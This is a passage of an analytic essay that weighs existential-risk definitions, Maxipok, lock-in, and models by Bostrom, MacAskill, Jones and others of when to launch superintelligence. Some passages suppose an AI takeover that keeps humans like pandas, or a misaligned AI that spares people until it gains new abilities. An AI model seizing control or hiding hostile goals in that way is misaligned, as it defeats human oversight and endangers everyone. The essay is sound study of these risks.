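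Bostrom's terms give Barnett some support. If "humanity" covers any intelligent life from Earth, a takeover by flourishing machines need not count as extinction, and it would be a failure only if the machines made poor use of what they had won. Nor is the survival of the human species enough to make a transition successful. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) count an AI takeover that creates a nearly worthless future as an existential catastrophe, even if the AI keeps some humans alive, much as humans keep giant pandas.

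Long before Barnett wrote, Bostrom explained why a busy machine civilisation might be worth very little. In a passage quoted in *Takeoff & Takeover* (Raemon, 2022), he imagines a society more intricate than any today in which no being is conscious or has any welfare that matters. He calls it "A Disneyland with no children," and it counts as a flawed realisation on the 2013 list.

Barnett thinks this fear rests on the mistaken assumption that biology has some special quality that computers cannot reproduce. That is unfair to Bostrom, who included minds running on computers in his estimates of future lives. A person can believe that machines could be conscious and still worry that the ones in charge would not be, since their builders may have wanted only productivity. Bostrom also worries that conscious machines might be much less happy than they could have been, or very happy but without something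 else that a good future needs.

Barnett makes a stronger argument when he asks why a future under human control should be better. The astronomical part of the loss is the difference in value between the human and machine civilisations. If the machines' future were worth 99 per cent as much as a human one with 10²³ lives, the loss would still be equivalent to 10²¹ lives, far more than the eight billion people now alive. But if it were worth 1 per cent more, the same arithmetic would count killing everyone as a gain, and most people would conclude that something is wrong with the arithmetic. Which case is likelier depends on what kind of minds would end up in control in each future, and neither man offers much evidence about that. The answer hardly matters for people now alive, because they would be dead in both cases.

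### Whose idea of a good future

A surviving civilisation can also fail by settling on mediocre values. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, it might seem ideal but be badly flawed, and perhaps nobody would ever notice.

Someone therefore has to judge which futures are flawed. Bostrom accepts this and says that existential risk is partly an evaluative idea, like democracy. A black hole is clearly not a democracy, but people cannot decide whether some countries are democracies without making value judgments. He thinks extinction and stagnation, the other half of his list, avoid this difficulty because their definitions are purely factual. The definitions are factual, but his choice of technological maturity as what humanity must not miss already reflects a view of what is worth having.

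In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue, as their main objection, that defining risk by lost value ties the whole field to one group's values. Those values are transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the view that some choices should be decided by their far-future effects. Few people hold even one of these views. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism. Their test case is a sustainable and fair world that lasts a billion years without major technical progress. Bostrom puts it in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone soon, and Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people would find this wrong. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, likewise describe the first wave of research on existential risk as explicitly transhumanist.

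Bostrom tried to show that concern about existential risk does not depend on utilitarianism. He quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who grounds our duty to the future in loyalty to humanity's shared projects, such as a more just society, science, art and the lives of our grandchildren. Bostrom also thought it plausible that most people, after informed deliberation, would favour reducing existential risk. Cremer and Kemp answer that such arguments explain why many moral views condemn extinction, but not why people who hold those views should give the far future such overwhelming weight. This seems right. On Adams's view, a world that had music, scholarship and grandchildren for a billion years would be mostly a success, even if its science eventually ran out of new discoveries.

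In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord instead defines existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential, without specifying what that potential is. He proposes that people first make the world safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" to work it out. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can protect a potential without some idea of what it includes. Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, but someone who cares mainly about equality or virtue might not. Making the world safe also forces people to choose between values before any reflection begins, for instance when a government considers mass surveillance as a defence against engineered viruses. Cremer and Kemp see an advantage in Bostrom's definition because he states his transhumanist commitments openly, so readers can allow for them.

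Cremer and Kemp propose to study the chances of extinction and of global catastrophe separately from the ethics of which societies are worth having. This would at least prevent journalists from reporting Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as a one-in-six chance of extinction, as they have repeatedly done. Transhumanists would lose little by accepting the proposal. They could still maintain that a permanent standstill would be terrible, but they would have to argue for that claim instead of assuming it in a definition. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that the eventual decision would still involve values. A government that knows precisely how much a ban would reduce the risk of extinction must still decide how much freedom or progress to give up for that reduction.

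### Whether futures are all or nothing

MacAskill and Assadi share longtermists' concern for the far future but reject Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. They ask why longtermists should care only about *drastic* losses.

Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could build a virus that kills everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but would also entrench authoritarian control and make every later period 5 per cent less valuable. Set the value of the undamaged future at 100. Without the government, the expected value is 99. With it, humanity certainly survives to enjoy a future worth 95. A follower of Maxipok would choose the government anyway. (If the risk were above 5 per cent, the government would be worth its price.)

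MacAskill and Assadi turn this into a general formula. Let P be the chance that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if it does. An action that changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P and K changes the expected value of the future by

(P − P₀) × K₀ + P × (K − K₀).

The term before the plus sign is the gain from safety, and the term after it is the gain from a better future for those who survive. For the world government, these are +1 and −5, which add up to the fall from 99 to 95. Maxipok is reliable only if the second term is always small compared with the first. That would be true if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best, and no action could produce one in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom himself has written that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely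 futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

He also offered a reason, suggesting that many reasonably good civilisations would improve over time until they were on the best possible track. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity capturing any object that comes close enough, but they doubt it would happen. An immortal dictator who ruled the world, for example, might discover what is morally best and not care, or avoid moral arguments in case they changed his mind. A more hopeful argument is that people's appetite for comforts runs out but their wish to do good may not, so humanity's extremely rich descendants would spend nearly everything on moral aims. But those aims could be mistaken, and people might fill galaxies with temples to their god. Some selfish wishes also never run out, such as a collector's wish for more items or people's wish to be the richest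 person alive.

Another defence of Dichotomy starts from the idea that goodness has a ceiling. Few people would trade a world of a hundred billion happy, free people, with a healthy planet and no wars, for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something better still. This suggests that such a world is already close to the best possible. If so, surviving secures most of the value that a future could have. But it is hard to believe that badness has a floor, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. MacAskill and Assadi put the number of star systems within reach at roughly 10²². With a low ceiling and no floor, a future that used all of them to produce suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a tiny chance of that would make human survival undesirable on balance. A believer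 in the ceiling could avoid this conclusion by insisting on a floor as well, but would then have to say that beyond some point more torture hardly matters.

Dichotomy could also be true because the very best use of matter and energy is thousands of times better than any other likely use. A civilisation that missed it would then have achieved almost nothing by comparison. A little evidence supports such extremes. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and in one survey more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave the same way. Most people would probably not give up ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for a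 one-in-a-thousand chance of ten years of the best experience possible. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which is sensible because nobody knows what the best possible experience would be like.

Their strongest argument does not require an answer to any of this. Several groups with different values may divide the future's resources. If a group that would use its resources superbly controls 30 per cent of the stars and the others waste theirs, the future achieves 30 per cent of its potential, which is neither a catastrophe nor a triumph. A small increase in that group's share would be a lasting gain even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same. The argument works best when there are only a few groups. With millions of them, good and bad uses might average out to about the same total whatever anyone did today, and survival would again be the main thing worth influencing.

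### How a choice could become permanent

Even if middling futures are possible, longtermists have reason to aim at better ones only if the improvement lasts. Dictatorships have fallen and moral fashions have changed, so one might expect the effects of everything short of extinction to fade eventually. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support the narrower aim of keeping some human-originated civilisation in existence, rather than Maxipok. That aim would not require preventing an AI takeover, since the AI would itself be such a civilisation.

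They also expect that the effects of some choices will stop fading over time. They define lock-in as entering a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and they think it at least as likely as extinction this century. One possible cause is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, because it might let a regime last indefinitely. Human rulers die and their successors reinterpret the rules, but an AI system that enforced a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and compare itself with the original to check that its goals had not drifted.

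Space settlement could have a similar effect. The distances between stars may make a settled star system very hard to conquer, even for a much richer attacker. If so, whoever arrived first could stay for good, and the original division of star systems would fix which values governed each one.

Ordinary politics might then have permanent consequences. A dictator who secures power for ten years could use that time to secure twenty more, and reach AGI within those twenty. To prevent this, MacAskill and Assadi suggest spreading power among the institutions that govern AGI, requiring governments to renew major treaties on digital minds and space at fixed intervals, and temporarily banning the settlement of space. They also mention slowing AGI development to give people longer to deliberate. This reason for delay would apply even if AGI endangered no one's life, but it assumes that the people in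 power after the delay would be at least as wise as those in power now.

All this describes what the technology might allow, not whether anyone will build it or whether it will work. An exact copy of a constitution still needs interpreting in circumstances its drafters never imagined, and an AI that keeps learning may come to understand its instructions differently. But past dictatorships are also a weak comparison, because none of them could make loyal copies of its police that never die.

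### Surviving multiplied by flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates how much could be gained by improving the futures in which humanity survives. He treats the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers. "Surviving" is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. "Flourishing" is how good the future will be if that loss is avoided, as a share of the best feasible future. He puts Surviving above 80 per cent and Flourishing below 10 per cent, and uses 80 and 10 per cent in his illustration.

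The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the best feasible one. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of two percentage points. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would add as much value as removing every risk to survival. The table gives two more of MacAskill's examples, then two that use the same method but are less favourable to his case.

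| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect safety | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 points | 25 points | 1 |
| 5% | 50% | 47.5 points | 2.5 points | about 1/19 |

Someone as pessimistic about AI as Yudkowsky would be in the last row or below it, and would have strong reason to work on survival first. MacAskill's ranking therefore depends on being fairly optimistic about the transition and pessimistic about what people will do afterwards.

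The ratios compare complete solutions, which nobody can deliver. Because the two numbers multiply, raising either by a tenth of its present size adds the same amount. In practice, the choice depends on which is easier to raise, and MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his position. Engineers can test a vaccine or a containment system, but it is much less clear how anyone today could improve the values of a civilisation a million years from now. He therefore claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. In favour of work on flourishing, he notes that nearly everyone already has selfish reasons to avoid disaster, while few people work on making a good far future better. He also suspects that a world that only narrowly escapes extinction would be badly coordinated and flourish less than average, which lowers the value of saving it.

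He and Fin Moorhouse measure Flourishing against a best feasible future, which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future worth 10 per cent of that could be wonderful by present standards, so the low figure does not mean that he expects life to be bad.

### When a bad future is bad enough to count

Bostrom presented Maxipok as a rule of thumb. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt thinks it is a "type error" to call such a rule false. He thinks it is more useful to ask how often the rule gives good advice compared with other rules people might follow. By that standard, the world government example shows only that Maxipok sometimes fails, which Bostrom never denied.

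Cotton-Barratt also defends a weaker form of Dichotomy. He finds it plausible that most lock-ins that steer civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it less than a tenth as good as it would otherwise have been. Those lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, so a follower of Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. He allows for exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not.

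MacAskill's own figures show that much of this dispute could be about how to classify futures. Suppose that nine in ten of the futures in which humanity "survives" are worth 1 per cent of the best, and the tenth is worth 90 per cent. The average is about 10 per cent, as he estimates. But Bostrom would count the nine poor futures as flawed realisations if nobody could repair them, and the chance of existential catastrophe would then be 92 per cent instead of 20. Almost everything MacAskill calls work on flourishing would then count as work on existential risk. If every surviving future were instead worth about 10 per cent, no sharp line would separate failure from success, and Maxipok would be of little help. Both cases fit MacAskill's estimated average, so that estimate does not settle which is closer to the truth.

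The disagreement is real where losses are moderate, as with the world government's 5 per cent. Cotton-Barratt objects that MacAskill and Assadi show that better actions than Maxipok's can exist, but not that people who looked for them would do better overall. He has a point, because MacAskill and Assadi recommend attention to "grand challenges", which they define as events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth, and nobody can measure effects on the far future that precisely. Avoiding extinction also has a political advantage, because rival governments that agree on little else can agree on that, while a plan to improve the values that will govern the galaxy gives them a new source of conflict.

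MacAskill tries to avoid that dispute by not committing to any particular ideal. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a condition in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can thrive, and people make the big decisions carefully with most possible futures still open. Bostrom gave similar advice in 2013, writing that because people may be confused about what is valuable, they should preserve and improve their ability to find out. Cremer and Kemp's objection to the Long Reflection applies to both proposals, because keeping some futures open can mean closing others. For example, a society cannot keep both the option of remaining wholly human and the option of racing to build its successors.

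MacAskill's ratio of 36 may matter little to someone who mainly wants to escape ageing. A future worth a tenth of the best feasible one might still give everyone now alive a cure for ageing and more happiness than they have ever known, so nearly everything at stake for them depends on surviving to see it. MacAskill himself says that special obligations to people in the present generally favour work on survival. But Bostrom noticed that someone who stops ageing, or moves to a computer, might live for millions of years, so the distant future would be part of their own life and being stuck in a mediocre one would be a personal misfortune.

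## The case for speed from the people now alive

Someone who hopes to escape ageing has to live until the transition comes and then survive it. Bostrom conceded this in the 2003 paper in which he ranked safety above speed. He wrote that a utilitarian who cares only about existing people must balance the risk that those people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe that ends the species.

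Bostrom reached this conclusion by asking what existing people stand to lose. If none of them will live to benefit from the settlement of space, extinction would take about forty years of life from each. He thought this a huge disaster, but comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but not overriding. But he also thought that nobody should put the chance of radical life extension within present lifetimes much below 1 per cent, because people have been so bad at forecasting technology. Those who lived to benefit might gain billions of years of life with far greater mental powers. Extra money soon stops making a rich person happier, but Bostrom saw no clear reason why the same should be true of extra health and intelligence. Even a small chance of such a life could therefore outweigh everything else a person now alive has at stake.

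More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) put numbers on this balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Without surgery, the patient faces a small chance of death each day, and these chances add up. Surgery carries a large immediate chance of death, but the patient can expect many healthy years if it succeeds. Bostrom argues that this comparison fits better than Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is in no danger, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day. He writes entirely from the standpoint of people who already exist and leaves the impersonal view for later work.

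### Launch now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. If it never does, he assumes the average person has forty years left, roughly the difference between life expectancy at birth, which is 73, and the median age, which is a little over 30. If a launch succeeds, he assumes medicine will keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people of about that age in rich countries die at a rate of around 0.07 per cent a year. If that rate never rose with age, they would live another 1,400 years on average.

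Let x be the catastrophe probability, the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. At exactly 97 per cent, everyone would die immediately in 97 cases out of 100 and live for 1,400 years in the other three, which averages out at 42 years. The limit is so high because the prize is thirty-five times as large as the stake.

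Bostrom also considers the case in which life after the launch is better as well as longer. The table gives the highest probability of catastrophe at which launching still raises quality-adjusted life expectancy.

| Life expectancy after success | Life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

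The second row is for people who doubt that superintelligence would end ageing. If it added only twenty years to the average life, the limit would fall to one in three. Most people would still expect a defensible policy to carry much less risk than that, which is a reason to examine the model closely as well as the policy.

### When to launch

A delay can be worthwhile if safety research makes a later launch less dangerous. Bostrom therefore builds a second model in which the risk falls over time. It has five quantities:

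- p0 is the catastrophe probability of a launch today.
- g is the fraction of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year. If g is 10 per cent, a risk of 50 per cent falls to 45 per cent after one year and to 40.5 per cent after two.
- r is the same rate of progress expressed for continuous time, r = −ln(1 − g), where ln is the natural logarithm.
- m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5 per cent.
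- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.

The delay that gives existing people the longest life expectancy is then

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)].

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once.

The formula comes from comparing the gain and loss from waiting slightly longer. If the risk is currently p, waiting lowers it at a rate of r × p a year. People who die while waiting, at the rate m0, lose the prize only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is m0 × (1 − p). Waiting also brings a tiny gain, m1, because a year spent waiting is still a year of life, worth 1/1,400 of the prize. Gain and loss are equal when p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). Waiting is worthwhile while the risk is above this level, and t* is how long safety work takes to reduce the risk to it.

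Suppose the risk today is 50 per cent. The table shows what follows for three rates of safety progress.

| Yearly safety progress | Launch once risk is below | Best wait | Risk at launch | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | 50% | 700 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 9.4 years | 18.6% | 910 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 1,230 years |

These waits match those in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for the same cases. With 1 per cent progress, the first year of waiting would cut the risk by only half a percentage point. During that year 2.5 per cent of people would die, and a launch would have saved half of them, so waiting would lose more lives than it saved. With 50 per cent progress, waiting is well worth it at first, but after four years hardly any risk remains. The middle case has the longest wait because progress is fast enough to justify the deaths during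 the wait but too slow to remove most of the risk soon. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives a wait of at most about 9.6 years at any rate of progress.

Waiting longer than that can be worse in this model than launching today. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, a thirty-year wait would reduce it from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. But more than half of the people now alive would die before the launch, and the average life expectancy would be 668 years, less than the 700 from launching today.

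Long waits are best only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. At a starting risk of 99 per cent, the best wait is 35.5 years with 1 per cent progress and 58 years with 0.1 per cent. For a 95 per cent risk and 1 per cent progress, Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years but the formula gives 31.4, so the table entry looks like a mistake. If safety work achieves nothing, launching immediately is best at any risk below the 97 per cent limit. *full speed ahead*, a commentary on the paper, highlights this recommendation to launch at a risk of 95 per cent, and finds the exclusive focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom.

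### What a year of waiting costs

Bostrom assumes a constant death rate that gives people forty more years on average, which means that 2.5 per cent of them die each year. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 per cent of eight billion people. The model overstates deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three, because real death rates start low for most people and climb steeply in old age.

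Putting a death rate of 1 per cent into the formula, to allow for some ageing of the population during the wait, lengthens the best delay from 9.4 years to about 17 in the middle case and from 3.9 years to 5.2 in the fast case. In the slow case, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting about seven and a half years. Existing people would still have reason not to wait for near-perfect safety. But Bostrom's remark that the best delay is typically a single-digit number of years depends a good deal on a simplification he made to keep the mathematics manageable.

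The real death toll also makes it possible to check Barnett's two trades, the year's delay for ten percentage points of risk that he would accept and the decade for one point that he would refuse. With eight billion people alive, each percentage point of risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The first trade therefore prevents 800 million expected deaths and costs at most 62 million lives that superintelligence might have saved. The second prevents 80 million and costs up to 620 million. (Barnett says nearly a billion, which is too high at present death rates but does not affect his verdict.)

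Anyone who counts only people now alive, and expects superintelligence to end ageing, should agree with Barnett about both trades. On this view, a year of delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by roughly three-quarters of a percentage point, so one percentage point of safety is worth about fifteen months of delay. Bostrom's 2003 paper valued the same percentage point at more than ten million years of delay on the impersonal view. No plausible correction to the death rate or the probability of catastrophe could close a gap that large.

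Barnett's examples settle little, because both lie far from the rule's break-even point. A ten-year delay that cut the risk by eight points would roughly break even, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a given pause would cut it by six points or twelve.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then changes his assumptions about what people want from their extra years. The next table keeps the starting risk at 50 per cent and adds his complications one at a time.

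| What people care about | Wait with 1% progress | With 10% progress | With 50% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| The same, with aversion to risk | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting makes people more cautious because it reduces the value of the long life they could gain much more than that of the ordinary life they would risk. If someone cares 3 per cent less about each successive year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years to them now, and an ordinary forty-year expectancy is worth 18. The long life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, instead of thirty-five times as much. If no safety progress were possible, such a person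 would be better off never launching if the risk were above 44 per cent.

A better life after the launch shortens the justified wait, because people lose more by waiting for it. But this effect is limited. With 10 per cent progress and the same discount rate, even an infinitely good life would justify waiting about three and a half years, since people would want the best possible chance of getting it. Better lives can also reverse the effect of discounting. With 10 per cent progress, if life after the launch is at least about a quarter better than life now, the formula gives a *shorter* wait to people who discount more, because impatient people dislike having to wait for the good years.

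A risk-averse person values each extra year of life less than the one before. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin if heads doubled their remaining life and tails killed them at once. He models this aversion with the function u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where x is the length of life a person gets and γ (gamma) measures how quickly additional life loses its value. If γ is zero, every year counts equally. Bostrom's middle estimate for γ is 0.26, which he takes from health economists' studies of how people value length of life.

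If safety progress is fast, the choice is fairly easy, since all four rows recommend waiting between three and four years. If progress is slow, the recommended wait ranges from zero to twenty-nine years, depending on attitudes that vary from person to person and that people are often unsure of. Nobody knows which column applies, and finding out would require measuring how quickly research is reducing the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

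### If superintelligence mainly makes people rich

Two papers by economists reach more cautious conclusions than Bostrom does, largely because the benefit in their basic models is wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use. He asks how long a society should run the AI before shutting it down and living on the gains.

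The answer depends on how much people would pay for a year of life. American estimates put its value at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent chance of losing a year's worth of life is therefore about as bad as losing 6 per cent of a year's consumption. Growth adds 10 per cent, so starting the AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them, so a year of life becomes worth more relative to a year's consumption. They should switch the AI off once that ratio reaches ten.

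How soon that happens depends again on curvature, but here γ measures how quickly extra *consumption* loses its value (written as η in Ramsey's discounting formula). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If it is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit, however wealthy people become.

| γ | Consumption grows to | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
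| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

A society with a γ of 1 should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich, whereas a society with a γ of 2 should stop after four and a half years. But if the danger is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, the cost is 12 per cent of consumption from the start, and no society in the table should switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk figures. His model is useful mainly as a warning that differences in assumptions too small for anyone to measure can change the recommended period of use from forty years to zero.

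Because of the upper limit on wellbeing, even infinite wealth would not justify a large risk of death. In Jones's model with a γ of 2, an average American already has six-sevenths of the wellbeing that unlimited consumption could provide, and so should refuse any single gamble on unlimited wealth with more than a one-in-seven chance of death. With a γ of 3, the highest acceptable risk is about 8 per cent.

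Jones makes one major exception, which brings him much closer to Bostrom. If AI also leads to medicine that lowers death rates, large existential risks can become tolerable even for people with a high γ. Jones says extra years of life are "in the same units" as the risk of death, so they don't lose their appeal as people grow rich. He and Bostrom therefore disagree less about how cautious people are than about what superintelligence would give them. Someone who expects a huge economic boom but only ordinary medical progress should be as cautious as the societies Jones describes.

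The problem of curvature still applies to longer lives, though, at least to some extent. Suppose a person's attitude to risk follows Bostrom's function. Then the largest chance of immediate death they would accept to double their remaining life determines the largest chance they should accept for the full gain he considers, an increase from 40 years to 1,400.

| Accepts, to double remaining life | Should accept, for 1,400 years |
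|---|---|
| 50% chance of death | 97% |
| 40% (Bostrom's middle estimate) | 93% |
| 25% | 77% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 1% | 5% |

Under Bostrom's middle estimate, a person would accept a 40 per cent chance of dying today to have eighty more years instead of forty. Many people would think that reckless, especially if they have young children. Someone who would accept no more than a 5 per cent chance should refuse to launch at a risk of one in four, even for 1,400 years of life. The health economists behind the estimate presumably studied choices about years within a normal lifespan, so extending their curve to lives longer than anyone has lived takes some faith.

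Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk. In their best scenario, a friendly AI runs a fully automated economy, which grows about as fast as computing hardware improves, historically 20 to 30 per cent a year. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and might give up the technology if the risk could not be eliminated. In their model, growth can outweigh extinction only if wellbeing has no upper limit, and even then the planner would still pay a lot for safety.

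That doesn't answer Bostrom directly, because they weigh the risk against growth rather than centuries of extra life. But their call for more safety research fits his model well. In his table, raising safety progress from 10 to 50 per cent a year adds 320 years to life expectancy and shortens the wait by more than half. Someone who wants superintelligence soon for personal reasons therefore has as much reason as anyone to want good safety research.

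Growiec and Prettner also consider a danger that Bostrom's single-launch model leaves out. An AI with the wrong goals might spare people for years, until it gained some new ability or a slowly growing risk led to catastrophe. Bostrom's estimate of 1,400 years comes from assuming that a launch which does not kill everyone immediately has made the world safe for good. If a 1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe remained, life expectancy after a "successful" launch would be 93 years, and the launch-or-never limit would fall from 97 per cent to 57 per cent. Thorstad's doubts about whether danger will ever fall to a low level, which he raised against the case for safety, therefore weaken the case for speed too.

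These models are easy to get wrong. In a post that borrows the title *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's analysis to ask whether pausing could be worthwhile. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had made it return local optima instead of the best overall solutions. In the corrected version, a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

### What else existing people want

Most people care about more than how long they will live and how pleasant it will be. When Bostrom posted his paper on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who worry about AI, one reader objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy, the world to survive, and life to remain understandable to them. A failed launch would defeat all three wishes, and even a successful one might leave people in a world they can't understand.

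Bostrom answered that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a better view, or one party in a "moral parliament", where someone unsure which ethical theory is right gives each theory some votes. He also pointed out that although grandparents may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, the grandchildren may want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents.

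This covers the wish that particular relatives should live, but not the wish that humanity should continue. Someone who holds that only existing people matter can still count the wish for humanity to continue, because existing people have it. Bostrom's models leave it out. As he says, everyone alive today will die if nobody builds superintelligence, but their grandchildren will not all die with them, and that matters a great deal to many people.

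People disagree about how strong this wish is. One of Bostrom's critics on the forum pointed to climate policy and rules for storing nuclear waste, where governments plan decades or centuries ahead. Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on such things than on comforts for the present population, and that they leave their successors large debts. Both points are fair, and they suggest that people care somewhat about the distant future, but much less than about themselves.

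Even a modest concern for future generations changes the answer a good deal. Another reader suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of them all. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, people who consider only their own life expectancy do best to wait 9.4 years and launch at 18.6 per cent risk, which gives them 910 years. Giving up a tenth of that would let them wait nearly twenty years, when the risk would be about 6 per cent. Many people might willingly make that sacrifice to remove two-thirds of the remaining risk.

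Some readers complained that Bostrom treats death as the worst possible outcome. A superintelligence, or a small group that controlled one, could keep people alive in misery, and a measure whose lowest value is zero years of life can't count that as worse than death. But Bostrom mentions that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might also let some or all humans live, in which case the chance of losing control could be higher than the chance of dying. The possibility of lasting misery seems more serious for anyone deciding whether to launch, because people who fear it more than death would demand a lower risk than Bostrom recommends in any of his tables.

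### Longer lives without superintelligence

The comparison between 40 years and 1,400 assumes that ageing will kill nearly everyone unless superintelligence prevents it. If researchers might cure ageing by other means, people have more to lose from a catastrophe. Suppose researchers have a 20 per cent chance of doing so in time for people now alive, who would then also live for 1,400 years. Life expectancy without superintelligence would be 312 years instead of 40, and the launch-or-never limit would fall from 97 to 78 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance of a cure, the limit would be 49 per cent.

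Bostrom agrees that a medical breakthrough, or even the firm expectation of one, could justify a much longer delay. Several readers thought it strange that he modelled the pace of safety research in detail but never estimated how likely a breakthrough was. The complaint is justified, since this probability can halve his most striking figure. He replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

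Barnett is more pessimistic. He thinks better medical software alone will not cure ageing, because new treatments also need factories, supply chains and supporting industries. In his view, only general-purpose AI could build all of that quickly, and its general usefulness also makes it dangerous. If he is right, people cannot get most of the benefit without most of the risk. But his argument is about how quickly a cure could arrive, and someone aged thirty may be able to wait for a slower one.

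People who believe in cryonics would also lose less by waiting. Bostrom told a reader that there is a decent chance present methods already preserve people well enough, but that hardly anyone signs up and the social obstacles look formidable. The few who have signed up might be revived after the transition if they die before it, which gives them a selfish reason to be more patient than other people.

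### The 97 per cent figure is not a verdict

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the catastrophe probability could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die when superintelligence arrives. A reader on LessWrong thought this undid much of the argument. A launch might be certain to kill 97 per cent of people and to give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. In the launch-or-never model, this is exactly as good as a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies, but nearly everyone would call it an atrocity. The reader added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should find Bostrom's gamble worse than the atrocity, which at least leaves survivors who could have children.

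Bostrom replied that he had meant to show only that, on the model's assumptions, a launch at any risk below 97 per cent would raise life expectancy, not that a risk that high is acceptable. The model leaves out how years of life are shared out and whether people value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth, so he went on to build more complicated models. He also saw a moral difference between killing people chosen by lottery and allowing a technology to go ahead. He added that even a fair lottery would leave some people with vastly more than others, and that egalitarians may object to this inequality in itself.

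He is right about what the figure means, and people who quote it as Bostrom's view of the tolerable risk are misrepresenting him. Bostrom's paper states that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But the reader replied, with good reason, that under the more complicated models, too, the best time to launch often comes while the risk is still high. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch on the basic timing model is after nearly nine years, when the risk is still 32 per cent. The models cannot distinguish that launch from a plan to kill a third of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries, which would horrify most people.

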